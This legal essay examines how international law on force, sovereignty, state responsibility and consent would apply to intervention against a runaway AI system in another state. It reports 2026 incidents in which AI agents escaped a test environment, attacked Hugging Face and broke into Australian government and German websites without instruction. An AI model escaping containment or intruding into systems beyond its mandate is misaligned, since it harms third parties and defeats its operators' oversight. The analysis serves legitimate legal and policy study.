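# Intervening in a State That Has Lost Control of Its AI: International Law and Legitimacy

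## The ban on force, its exceptions and the case to be tested

Loss of control of an AI system means that the system acts against its operators' wishes and neither they nor their government can reliably stop it. If this happened in one country, other governments might want to act there by sending engineers, shutting down computers over the network or, at the extreme, bombing them. International law restricts much of this, and forbids military force unless one of a few exceptions applies. No state has yet used force on this ground, but the possibility has become less remote. In late September 2026, the press reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions. Tsvetelina van Benthem lists this among several incidents in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

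Some writers define loss of control more strictly. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) quotes a definition under which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". On that view, nobody can stop the system. The looser definition allows that a foreign state might succeed where the host state has failed. Without that possibility, a foreign state would have little reason to intervene. The host state is the one whose territory holds the AI or the computers it mainly runs on. An affected state is one that the AI harms or threatens from abroad.

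### What the rules forbid

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its own territory. The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN, makes the "sovereign equality" of all members its first principle, so a small state has the same legal right to run its own affairs as a large one. Entering a state's territory without permission can infringe that right even if the entry does no harm. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, ruled on Nicaragua's complaint against the United States. American forces and agents had mined Nicaraguan waters and attacked ports and oil installations, and the United States had armed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. American aircraft had also flown over the country without permission, and the court held that the flights alone violated Nicaragua's sovereignty.

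The rule of non-intervention is narrower. The Court defined a prohibited intervention as one that uses coercion and bears on matters a state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. Good motives do not make such an intervention lawful. In the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970), the members agreed that no state may intervene in another's affairs "for any reason whatever".

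Both elements are hard to apply when the target is a runaway AI. How a country runs its power grid is normally its own business, but the Court added that domestic policy belongs to the state alone only so long as it breaks no international obligation. A government that lets an AI damage its neighbours may already have broken one. Coercion is even harder to establish. If the government itself wants the AI stopped, a foreign operation that disables it does not obviously force the government to do anything. The better objection is then that foreigners violated the state's sovereignty by acting on its territory without permission.

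Article 2(4) of the Charter bans members from threatening or using force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. A state that bombed a single data centre would have a weak defence in saying that it took no territory and overthrew no government, because those closing words are broad and, in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the Court refused to exempt limited operations. Britain had swept mines from Albanian waters after explosions damaged two of its warships, and it claimed a right to intervene to secure the mines as evidence. The Court rejected the claim, saying that such a right "would be reserved for the most powerful States". The same reasoning would apply to an affected state that wanted to seize servers to prove what an AI had done.

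Three exceptions to the ban have general recognition:

- Consent: a government may invite foreign forces onto its own territory.
- Security Council authorisation: the UN's fifteen-member Security Council may authorise military action, under Articles 39 and 42 of the Charter, once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
- Self-defence: under Article 51 a state may defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs", a phrase that covers only the gravest uses of force.

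An act is lawful if international law permits it, and legitimate if it is morally justified and widely accepted as such. The two usually coincide. The standard exception is NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, which an independent commission called illegal but legitimate. A government that thinks its action is right but knows it is unlawful can ask for understanding or leniency, but it cannot claim that it had a right to act, and other states have no duty to accept what it did.

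### How practice becomes law

The Charter binds its members as a treaty. Customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do, also binds them. The Court decided the Nicaragua case under customary law because an American reservation kept it from applying the Charter directly. No treaty deals with intervention against a runaway AI system, so anyone who claims a right to intervene beyond the Charter's exceptions has to find it in customary law.

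The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) give the accepted test. The Commission, a UN body of experts that works on codifying international law, requires "a general practice that is accepted as law". Practice is general if it is widespread, representative and consistent. It is accepted as law if states follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, known as *opinio juris*. The United Nations' annotated version, *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), gives the example of the red carpet that governments roll out for visiting heads of state. No government thinks the law requires this, so no rule results. A belief that something is law does not create a rule either if no practice supports it, and the Commission calls such a belief "mere aspiration". The practice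 need not last for any minimum period, but some time must pass, and the Commission rejects "instant custom".

A resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but the 1970 declaration matters because the Court treated states' consent to its text as evidence of what they believed the law to be.

The legal effect of the first air strike on a runaway AI would depend largely on how the attacker justified it. On the Court's reasoning in 1986, a plea of self-defence would confirm the ban on force even if the plea were bad, because the state would be appealing to an existing exception. If the attacker instead claimed a new right to destroy AI systems that nobody controls, the claim might begin to change the law, but only if other states shared it in principle. A purely political explanation would have less legal effect. American officials had at times justified intervening in other countries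 by pointing to their ideology, domestic policies or level of armaments, and the judges treated these as statements of policy rather than claims about the law.

The reactions of other governments also count. Their silence can be evidence of acceptance, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Silence about a secret operation is therefore little evidence of acceptance, because governments can't accept something they don't know about. According to the United Nations commentary, conduct that goes against a state's own interests is better evidence than conduct that serves them. By that standard, acceptance of a right of foreign intervention by a country with many data centres would be stronger evidence than acceptance by a country that wanted to intervene.

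Comparable cases also carry more weight than distant ones. So far, the only cases available for AI are distant: raids on nuclear plants, strikes on armed groups abroad, and relief operations after disasters. Each must be assessed on whether other states accepted the act as lawful and whether its facts resemble those of a runaway AI closely enough to count.

### A ladder of foreign action

In rising order of severity, a foreign government could intervene by offering help, imposing sanctions, interfering remotely with computers, carrying out covert sabotage, launching air strikes or sending troops. The Nicaragua judgment is useful here because the judges had to classify many different acts by the United States against Nicaragua.

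A state may lawfully offer engineers, spare generators or a technical warning, and the host may decline. Aid that bypasses the government can also be lawful if it is strictly humanitarian and given without discrimination to everyone in need, as the International Court of Justice said of food, clothing and medicine. A state that installed software uninvited to take a power station out of an AI's control could hardly rely on that statement, because such software is a different kind of aid.

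Sanctions are mostly lawful under customary law. The United States had stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo, and the Court did not regard these measures as prohibited intervention. It gave almost no reasons, and the ruling is hard to reconcile with the 1970 declaration, in which the UN General Assembly condemned economic measures that coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights. Treaties can set tighter limits, and the Court found that the embargo had broken a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce. In an AI crisis, the obvious sanctions would be to halt chip exports or withdraw foreign cloud services.

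Remote interference, in which a foreign agency might revoke the AI's credentials, wipe its files or switch off the servers from abroad, is the most contested step. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, says a state's sovereignty can be violated by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with or usurping inherently governmental functions. Van Benthem, in EJIL: Talk!, works from that list but notes a continuing debate over whether sovereignty is a binding rule of its own for cyber operations. The British government has argued since 2018 that it is not, and that a cyber operation below the level of force is unlawful only if it amounts to prohibited intervention. A neighbour could perhaps switch off a runaway AI remotely without breaking any rule under the British view, provided that it coerced nobody and the effects fell short of force.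 If sovereignty is a binding rule, the same act would probably violate it and need a legal excuse.

There is little doubt that covert sabotage counts as force, at least where something physical breaks. Agents who blow up a transformer, or malware that wrecks a cooling system, would cause the kind of damage that the Court treated as force in the case of the mines and the attacks on oil installations. The Court also found that the United States had committed a separate wrong by failing to warn shipping about the mines. States can also work through local groups. The Court held that arming and training the contras involved the threat or use of force, but that only giving them money was unlawful intervention and not force.

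Air strikes are the clearest use of force, whatever their target. Sending in ground troops would go further, because soldiers who hold a data centre or a control room also take over part of the host state's government. The 1970 declaration rules out military occupation that results from unlawful force. Troops who stayed until they were certain the AI was gone might stay for a long time, because copies of a program are hard to count.

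### The case and its four variants

Suppose an AI system has taken control of several data centres and part of the power grid in a host state. Its operators have tried and failed to shut it down, and no government ordered its actions. Foreign governments believe they could disable it, some by remote access and others only by destroying buildings. How the law applies depends on the host government's position and where the harm occurs, so the case needs four variants.

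1. The government asks for help. Foreign action then rests on consent, and the disputes will concern its limits: which sites, which weapons, for how long.
2. The government can no longer function, or it still issues statements but may be speaking under the AI's influence. A message that invites foreign troops, or one that tells them to keep out, may not express the state's will at all. Nor can an opposition party fill the gap, since the Court held that only the government's request, and not the opposition's, can justify intervention.
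3. The government denies the problem and refuses help while harm crosses the border, for instance through blackouts in a neighbouring country or attacks on foreign hospitals' computers. The host's right to refuse then collides with other states' right not to suffer harm from its territory.
4. The harm stays inside the country. People die there when power and water fail, but no other state suffers. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a state's failure to protect civilians from killing by non-state actors, which might include AI, can in some cases violate international law. If so, the host is in the wrong. It does not follow that others may use force to put it right: the Court denied states any right of collective armed response to wrongs short of an armed attack.

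A real crisis might pass through all four in a week. A government could deny the problem on Monday, ask for help on Wednesday and stop responding by Friday, so a foreign operation that began lawfully might lose its legal basis partway through.

No existing rule was written for a state that has lost control of its AI. The drafters of the UN Charter had armies in mind in 1945, and later lawyers extended the rules to guerrillas whom states sent or supplied. In both cases, people decide to attack. Sayapin wrote in *International Law for a Fragile World* in April 2026 that "international law remains structured around actors, while technological risk arises from systems". The laws of war have a narrower version of this problem. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes that their definition of an "attack" leaves open whether it covers an operation begun by an AI when no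 human selected the target. Customary law cannot fill the gap, because it depends on state practice and there is none. Lawyers have only recently taken up the question directly. In October 2026 the blog Future of Citizenship asked, in *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI.

Article 2(4)'s ban on force is general and makes no exception for new kinds of danger, so it applies even though, as Sayapin points out, there is no special rule for runaway AI. A state that wants to use force must rely on consent, Security Council authorisation or self-defence, or persuade other states that the law has changed.

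## What a state owes others when an AI on its territory causes harm abroad

In 2026, AI systems built by American companies broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. The damage was small and no government responded with force, but these intrusions are the best available test of what a state owes others when a company on its territory loses control of an AI.

### The intrusions of 2026 and who knew about them

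In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that no OpenAI employee directed the attack and that none knew of it for several days. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and told the public on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that OpenAI confirmed its part on 21 July. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had already seen models escaping their test environment in late May but let the evaluation run.

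In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the incident the most severe activity of its kind that it has found. But Hugging Face, like OpenAI, is based in the United States, so this is not the most useful case for international law.

The German case was more clearly cross-border. On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a notice board for other agents. The website's owner was the immediate victim, and the public learned of the takeover only months later. Van Benthem cites the report in EJIL: Talk!, along with Anthropic's admission five days later of a fourth intrusion by an early version of its Claude model.

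Australia's case is the best documented, and the only one of the three in which the victim was a government. On 18 June, already 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It took both public and non-public files. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister later tabled in parliament, show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order:

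- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public address for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there did not see the message until the following afternoon.
- The news took nine days from the date of the email to reach the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

Australia received no warning for 83 days, and OpenAI knew of the breach for at least 29 of them. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company said it delayed the warning because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. They add that the intrusions also affected New South Wales's crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department.

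Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach on 23 September in New York, where OpenAI's chief executive had addressed the UN Security Council earlier that day. Albanese said investigators did not believe the agent had reached personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). His government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans an AI safety law for 2027. He also promised "legal consequences", but nobody has yet taken such a case to court (Hall, *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer apologised again to members of parliament in October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

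Albanese's complaints were about OpenAI's conduct. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* observes that nobody suggests Washington ordered the intrusion, but that Australia would have assumed a deliberate political act if the company had been Russian or Chinese. The law of state responsibility does not allow that assumption, because a state that accuses another must show a legal link between the other government and the act, whichever government it is.

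### When an AI's act counts as the state's own

A state breaches international law only if the conduct counts in law as its own and violates an obligation it owes. The International Law Commission set out both conditions in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). These are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them as a statement of customary law. In the Medicare case, OpenAI has admitted that its model broke in, but that admission does not make the intrusion an act of the United States under the first condition.

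Article 4 attributes to a state everything its organs, including the armed forces, police and intelligence agencies, do in their official capacity. OpenAI is not a state organ. If a military unit had launched the agent, attribution would be easy. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, argues that such an operation is attributable to the unit's state whether or not the unit could have foreseen the result. Article 7 also covers organs that exceed their authority or disobey orders, so a government would struggle to avoid attribution for a runaway military AI by proving that it had forbidden what the AI did. Attribution would be harder if an AI escaped from a government laboratory before anyone had launched an operation. Schmitt treats autonomous systems as tools of the people who decide to use them, which points towards attribution,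 but no court has ruled on such an escape.

Article 5 attributes a private body's conduct to the state if the law empowers that body to exercise governmental authority and it is using that authority at the time. The Commission's examples include private security firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. Testing a commercial model is not an exercise of governmental authority, and selling software to ministries does not give a company that authority. A company's conduct could be attributed to the state if the government gave it legal power to police foreign computer networks and its AI ran out of control while doing so.

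Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice would not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States without proof that it had effective control over the operations in which they occurred. The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the International Court rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Regulating an AI company, or being its largest customer, meets neither test. Loss of control nearly rules out Article 8 by definition, since a government cannot direct an AI through a company that has lost control of it. A government that gives a contractor lawful instructions also does not generally take on the risk that the contractor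 will carry them out unlawfully.

Article 11 attributes conduct to a state that later acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice found that they had not acted for the state at first, but that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and decided that it should continue. General approval is not enough, so a government that welcomed the information a runaway AI had stolen would probably not meet the test. A government that ordered the company to keep the AI running abroad might.

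So the acts of a private company's runaway AI will usually not be legally attributable to any state, and Schmitt notes that without attribution a cyber operation generally does not violate international law. Just Security, an American forum on security law, describes the rules against using AI agents to cause physical harm or disrupt elections abroad, but those rules apply to states that use the agents. Bayer (2025), in *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations*, finds a similar gap in the law on political interference by powerful private actors.

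The Tehran judgment also shows that a state can be responsible even when the harmful acts are not attributed to it. Iran was in breach of its obligations from the first day, before it adopted the militants' acts, because it had done nothing to protect the embassy.

### The duty to stop harm leaving the country

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop its territory being used to harm other states. The leading authority is Corfu Channel, which arose after mines in Albanian waters killed more than forty British sailors. The Court did not decide who had laid the mines. Albania denied knowing about them, but the Court inferred that it must have known because it kept a close watch on that coast. The Court held Albania liable for failing to warn the ships, based on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states'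 rights.

The Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, applied the same idea to pollution from a private company. Sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, had drifted south and damaged farms and forests in the American state of Washington. The tribunal held that a state may not permit its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. It awarded the United States $78,000 and imposed operating limits on the smelter. The case is a weaker precedent because Canada had agreed by treaty to answer for the company's damage. Even so, the United States would find it awkward to contest the principle in an AI case, having once invoked it.

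In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on a river the countries share. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that to prevent harm, a state must adopt good legislation, enforce it with "a certain level of vigilance", and supervise public and private operators. Where an industrial project may do significant harm across a border, the state must also ensure that an environmental impact assessment is done. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and consult, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. It declined to order the operating mill dismantled.

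The Court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change described the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as a duty of conduct, with a stringent standard that depends on the available science, the gravity of the risk and each state's capabilities. Under the opinion, a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters even though their emissions are not its own acts. That reasoning also fits private AI developers well. But the opinion concerns environmental harm, and a government could fairly object that it does not cover harms such as a breached website.

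States disagree about whether the duty is binding for computer networks. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN listed it as a voluntary norm. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats it as binding law, but Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. Australia had taken a firmer position in 2020. According to the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Australia's position is that states "shoulder corresponding responsibilities" to ensure that activities on their territory do not harm others. Australia could quote that statement to Washington, but one state's position does not make a customary rule.

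### Testing the United States against the standard

A claimant must show that the home state knew or should have known of the danger, was able to act, and failed to take reasonable measures. The harm must also be serious enough and must infringe the claimant's rights.

The 2026 incidents support only a weak claim that the United States knew of the risk. OpenAI had seen models escaping in late May, but a company's knowledge is not automatically its government's, and nothing published shows that American officials knew. The German takeover and the Medicare breach both happened before the Hugging Face attack became public on 21 July. After that, any government with a leading AI developer on its territory had notice that models could leave a test environment and attack third parties, so a repetition would be much harder to excuse. In the Bosnian case, the Court held that the duty to prevent genocide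 arises once a state learns, "or should normally have learned", of a serious risk. If courts applied that test to AI, a government could not protect itself by never asking its companies for incident reports.

The United States clearly has the capacity to supervise OpenAI, since it can legislate for the company and inspect it. A small country that rents land to a foreign company's data centre may lack both the engineers and the legal powers to supervise the models there. It would owe less under the climate opinion's approach, but it might still have to cut the data centre's power when asked.

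The measures OpenAI took afterwards are some evidence of what was reasonable beforehand. By late September it had blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and improved its monitoring. It said the improved monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff. A regulator could have required these ordinary precautions, but hindsight exaggerates their value, because a state has to choose its rules before it knows which failure will occur. A duty on companies to report such intrusions is easier to defend as a minimum. Under Corfu Channel, a government must warn those at risk from a danger it knows about, and it can't do so if a company withholds the information for a month.

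A state may also need records held in another country to supervise an AI. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two(ish) Weeks in Review* (2026) summarises Cedric Pfeiler's similar argument about autonomous ships. A flag state must exercise effective control over its ships, but a ship's operating data may be stored on foreign servers and subject to privacy or export laws that no private contract can override. Pfeiler concludes that flag states need agreements with the states where the servers are. An AI developer's home state has the same problem if the company trains its models abroad, because it could hardly claim to supervise a system if it had no way to obtain the logs.

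Even a negligent home state might argue that the Medicare breach violated none of Australia's rights. The *Tallinn Manual* asks whether a private intrusion would have been unlawful if the territorial state had carried it out. Schmitt considers physical damage enough to violate sovereignty and reports a prevailing view that permanent loss of function is also enough. Below that level there is no consensus, and governments generally tolerate mere spying. The agent copied files and deleted nothing, so Australia's claim would probably fail on this approach. France, however, considers any cyberattack on French systems that is attributable to another state a breach of sovereignty, and Ireland counts interference with data as a breach. Lawfare attributes other states' caution to a trade-off, since a strict rule protects their own networks but limits what their agencies can do in foreign ones.

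### Whether a violation of sovereignty requires intent

In her October 2026 analysis, Van Benthem imagines a state that deploys an AI to defend itself, and the AI then mounts an operation abroad without the knowledge of the people in charge. Attribution is not the obstacle in this example, because the AI is the state's own system. But the obligation to respect sovereignty may or may not include a mental element such as intent. Van Benthem examines the problem using governments' published positions on international law in cyberspace, and assumes for this purpose that sovereignty is a binding rule.

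Under the Commission's Articles, whether fault matters depends on the particular obligation. Genocide requires intent by definition, while other rules depend only on what happened. Schmitt concludes that sovereignty is in the second group. If a state sends an AI to map a foreign network and the AI unexpectedly damages it, the state has violated sovereignty even though it wanted only information. Prohibited intervention, however, requires coercion, which implies an aim. An AI that accidentally deprived a government of a choice would not have coerced it in the legal sense.

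A government might argue that it made an honest and reasonable mistake. Human rights law and the laws of war accept that excuse in some circumstances, and the *Tallinn Manual* experts would accept it for a state that wrongly believed it had to defend itself. Schmitt rejects it for violations of sovereignty, because the victim would have to bear the harm from someone else's mistake with no right to reparation. He adds that the less control a state has over an operation, the more sense it makes for that state to bear the risk. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) gives a practical reason to look at effects rather than state of mind, which can be impossible to establish because AI systems are opaque.

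The effects-based view is better for AI because, if intent were necessary, a government could escape responsibility by deploying systems it did not understand. The same rule would bind a foreign state that came to help. If that state's software disabled the runaway AI but then spread to hospital computers in a third country, the state would have violated the third country's sovereignty, however careful its plans.

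### A duty to regulate before anything goes wrong

Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under it, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against grave and irreversible harm. They combine this principle with the right to life in human rights treaties, which requires governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. Together, they argue, the two create a positive duty to regulate now.

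This would ease the claimant's problem with knowledge, because a plausible risk would be enough even before a first disaster. But it depends on precaution binding governments in general, which they dispute. In Pulp Mills the Court said only that a precautionary approach may be relevant to interpreting the treaty before it. The climate opinion gives the argument some support by including precaution in environmental due diligence. The right to life also has limits, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's territory or jurisdiction, and the United States has long resisted extending them further. Even a court that accepted the whole argument would have to decide which regulations suffice, and catastrophic AI risk has no agreed measure comparable to a limit on sulphur dioxide. The argument is more persuasive against a government that does nothing than as a test for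 choosing between two regulatory systems.

### Force majeure as a defence

A host state that had lost control might plead force majeure. Article 23 excuses a breach if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, made it "materially impossible" to comply. The standard example is a military aircraft that a storm blows into foreign airspace. A runaway AI looks similar at first sight, because the government did not want the harm and could not stop it.

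The conditions for force majeure are hard to meet. In the 1990 Rainbow Warrior arbitration, which concerned French agents who had sunk a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand, the tribunal required absolute and material impossibility, so difficulty and expense were not enough. A government that could have cut electricity to the data centres but feared the economic cost would fail that test. A plea based on an unforeseen event would face a further obstacle, because after the summer of 2026 no government could easily claim that an AI escaping its developers was unimaginable.

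Under Article 23, a state also loses the excuse if the situation is due to its own conduct or if it assumed the risk. Licensing a dangerous system, or running one in a government laboratory, might amount to either. The Commission still allows the excuse to a state that contributed unwittingly, through something it did in good faith and would do differently in hindsight.

Force majeure adds little in a dispute about due diligence. A government that took all reasonable measures has not breached its duty and needs no excuse, while one that did not will have trouble relying on force majeure when its own neglect helped to cause the event. The plea would matter more if the state's own AI had violated another country's sovereignty without anyone intending it. Even if the plea succeeded, the state might still have to pay compensation for the victim's material loss, a question Article 27 leaves open.

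### What the injured state may demand

A state that has breached its duty must stop the breach if it is continuing, offer assurances against repetition where circumstances require them, and make full reparation. Reparation can mean restoring what was lost, paying for damage or giving satisfaction, such as a formal apology. In an AI case, stopping the breach would usually be most urgent, and the state would have to shut the system down, share the logs and warn everyone else at risk. OpenAI's apologies to Australia do not count as satisfaction from the United States, which would owe satisfaction only if it had committed a wrong itself.

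Compensation would be harder to obtain. The International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbian action would have averted the genocide. Australia would have to show that proper American regulation would have prevented the Medicare breach. It would also need a court with jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and the United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Domestic proceedings against the company are a more realistic way to impose the consequences Albanese promised.

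If the responsible state refuses to comply, the injured state may consider countermeasures, but Article 50 bars them from involving the threat or use of force. Failing to supervise a company is not in itself an armed attack, so it does not justify self-defence. Albania had to pay Britain almost £844,000 for the ships and men lost in the Corfu Channel, but the award did not make Britain's own minesweeping there lawful.

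## Intervention by invitation when the government is incapacitated or compromised

Britain's minesweeping in the Corfu Channel was unlawful, but it would have been lawful with Albania's consent. Consent is the simplest legal ground for foreign action against a runaway AI because it requires neither proof of an attack nor a UN vote. But an AI crisis could leave a government unable to decide freely or to communicate its decision.

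### What makes consent valid

Article 20 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* provides that an act does not wrong a state that has validly consented to it, so long as the act "remains within the limits of that consent". Whoever consents must have authority to speak for the state, and must consent freely and in advance. If the state approves only afterwards, it waives its claim, but the act was still unlawful when it happened. The state must also have actually expressed its consent, so an intervening state cannot argue that the host would have agreed if it could have been reached.

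The Commission puts the burden of proof on the state that relies on consent. Corten's position in *Intervention by Invitation* (2023) is consistent with this. He presumes that an intervention is lawful if the official government asked for it, but the intervening state must first show that the government really did invite it. A critic then has to show that the invitation was not enough, for instance because the operation denied the population its right to choose its own government. A state that bombed a data centre and then produced a dubious letter would fail to prove that it had been invited.

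### Who may speak for the state

In treaty law, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit the state without producing special authority. According to *Intervention by Invitation* (Nolte, 2011), an invitation to foreign troops must come from the highest available organ of the state, so that the state "speaks with one voice". This rule is hard to apply when people disagree about who the government is. The Institut de droit international (2009), a learned society of international lawyers, considered three tests while preparing a resolution on the subject: effective control, recognition and democratic legitimacy.

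Effective control depends on who actually runs the country. Nolte would normally accept that a government facing a rebellion has effective control if it still holds a sufficiently representative part of the territory. In the 1990s the Security Council authorised operations in Somalia, Haiti and Albania even though officials there had agreed to them. Corten takes this as a sign that the consent of leaders without real power was not enough.

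Legitimacy depends on who holds office under the country's constitution, usually through an election. Nolte thinks that, on this approach, a freely elected government can arguably still invite foreign troops after losing almost all control. Recognition depends on whom other states treat as the government. This criterion is the easiest to check but also the easiest to abuse, because a state that wants to intervene can recognise whichever politician is willing to invite it. Wippman, in *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent*, regards consent as a clear basis for intervention when a government is both widely recognised and in control of most of the country. Most disputed invitations come from people who meet only one of those conditions.

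### Five invitations and how other states received them

Soldiers killed Grenada's Prime Minister, Maurice Bishop, on 19 October 1983, and a military council took power. Six days later the United States invaded with contingents from six Caribbean countries. The allies said they had a request from Sir Paul Scoon, the Governor-General, who represented the Queen, Grenada's head of state. Gordon, Bilder and colleagues (1984), in *International Law and The United States Action in Grenada*, could not establish when Scoon made the request. By 21 October, Caribbean governments had decided to intervene. Scoon said he decided to seek help on the evening of the 23rd, and had asked for "not an invasion but help from outside". British newspapers reported that he signed the letter only after American troops had rescued him. His powers were also in doubt, because Bishop's government had limited him to the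 functions it advised him to perform.

Eleven members of the Security Council voted to condemn the invasion, but the United States vetoed the resolution. On 2 November the General Assembly voted 108 to 9 to pass its own resolution, *The situation in Grenada* (1983), which calls the intervention "a flagrant violation of international law". According to Nolte, most of the states that discussed Scoon's invitation denied that it was valid, and even the United States cited it as only one of several justifications.

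On 3 March 2014, Russia's UN ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, read the Security Council a letter dated 1 March in which Viktor Yanukovych asked President Putin to use Russian forces to restore order in Ukraine. Ukraine's parliament had voted Yanukovych out on 22 February. *Ousted Ukrainian president asks Putin to send Russian forces to Ukraine* (Finley, 2014) reported that he had since taken refuge in Russia. *Ukrainian President Requested Intervention* (RIA Novosti, 2014) reported on 4 March that he had not commented on the letter. Russian soldiers without insignia had begun seizing buildings in Crimea before 1 March, the date on the letter.

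The American and British governments described Russia's moves as a response to "an imaginary threat", according to DW's *Yanukovych 'asked for help'* (2014). Later that month, the General Assembly voted 100 to 11 to affirm Ukraine's existing borders. *The Yanukovych Letter* also objects that consent may be invalid if it manifestly violates a fundamental rule of the state's own law. This objection would apply even if Yanukovych had still been president, because Ukraine's constitution gives parliament the power to approve the entry of foreign troops.

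Houthi rebels took Yemen's capital, arrested President Abdo Rabbo Mansour Hadi and forced him to resign. He escaped to Aden and on 24 March 2015 wrote to Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for help, "including military intervention". Saudi Arabia began bombing two days later. Iran called the campaign aggression, but few other governments questioned its legal basis, and most criticism concerned the bombing of civilians. The Security Council had affirmed Hadi's legitimacy on 22 March, and in April it passed a resolution that took note of his letter, but it never authorised the campaign. Corten doubts the invitation was valid. Hadi had lost much of his control over Yemen, and it is hard to show that he would have kept it if the Houthis had received no foreign support.

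Adama Barrow won The Gambia's presidential election in December 2016, but the incumbent, Yahya Jammeh, refused to leave. On 19 January 2017 Barrow was sworn in at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and asked the West African bloc ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN for help. Senegalese troops crossed the border within hours or, by some accounts, had already crossed it. Jammeh left the country on 21 January. Barrow had controlled no territory, and his claim under domestic law was open to argument because the Gambian parliament had extended Jammeh's term by three months. The Security Council endorsed the region's recognition of Barrow as president but did not authorise force, although Senegal had wanted it to. Britain said that Barrow was entitled to ask for assistance, and other states did not challenge the operation.

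**Haiti, since 2023.** Prime Minister Ariel Henry and his cabinet asked for a foreign armed force in October 2022, when gangs held much of the capital. Henry was unelected; the president had chosen him shortly before he himself was assassinated in 2021. A year after the request, the Security Council authorised a Kenyan-led mission by thirteen votes, with China and Russia abstaining. China warned that outside help would achieve little without a legitimate and effective government. In March 2024, Henry signed an agreement in Nairobi on the deployment, and gang attacks closed the airport at home while he was still abroad. He resigned in April without having returned, and the first Kenyan police arrived in June under a transitional council. In September 2025 the Security Council approved a larger force to replace the mission.

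Effective control does not fully explain which invitations other states accepted, since they accepted Barrow's when he had none. Yanukovych and Barrow both wrote from abroad with a contested claim to the presidency. The main differences were that African governments and the Security Council had already accepted Barrow's election, and that few states shared Russia's view of who governed Ukraine. In Yemen, The Gambia and Haiti, the Council had identified the authorities it would deal with before foreign forces arrived. This does not prove a new customary rule, because the Council is a political body and ECOWAS would hardly have sought its approval if Barrow's invitation had seemed sufficient. But a government that had lost much of its country to an AI would be in a far better position if the Council said publicly that it was still the government.

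### Invitations during a civil war

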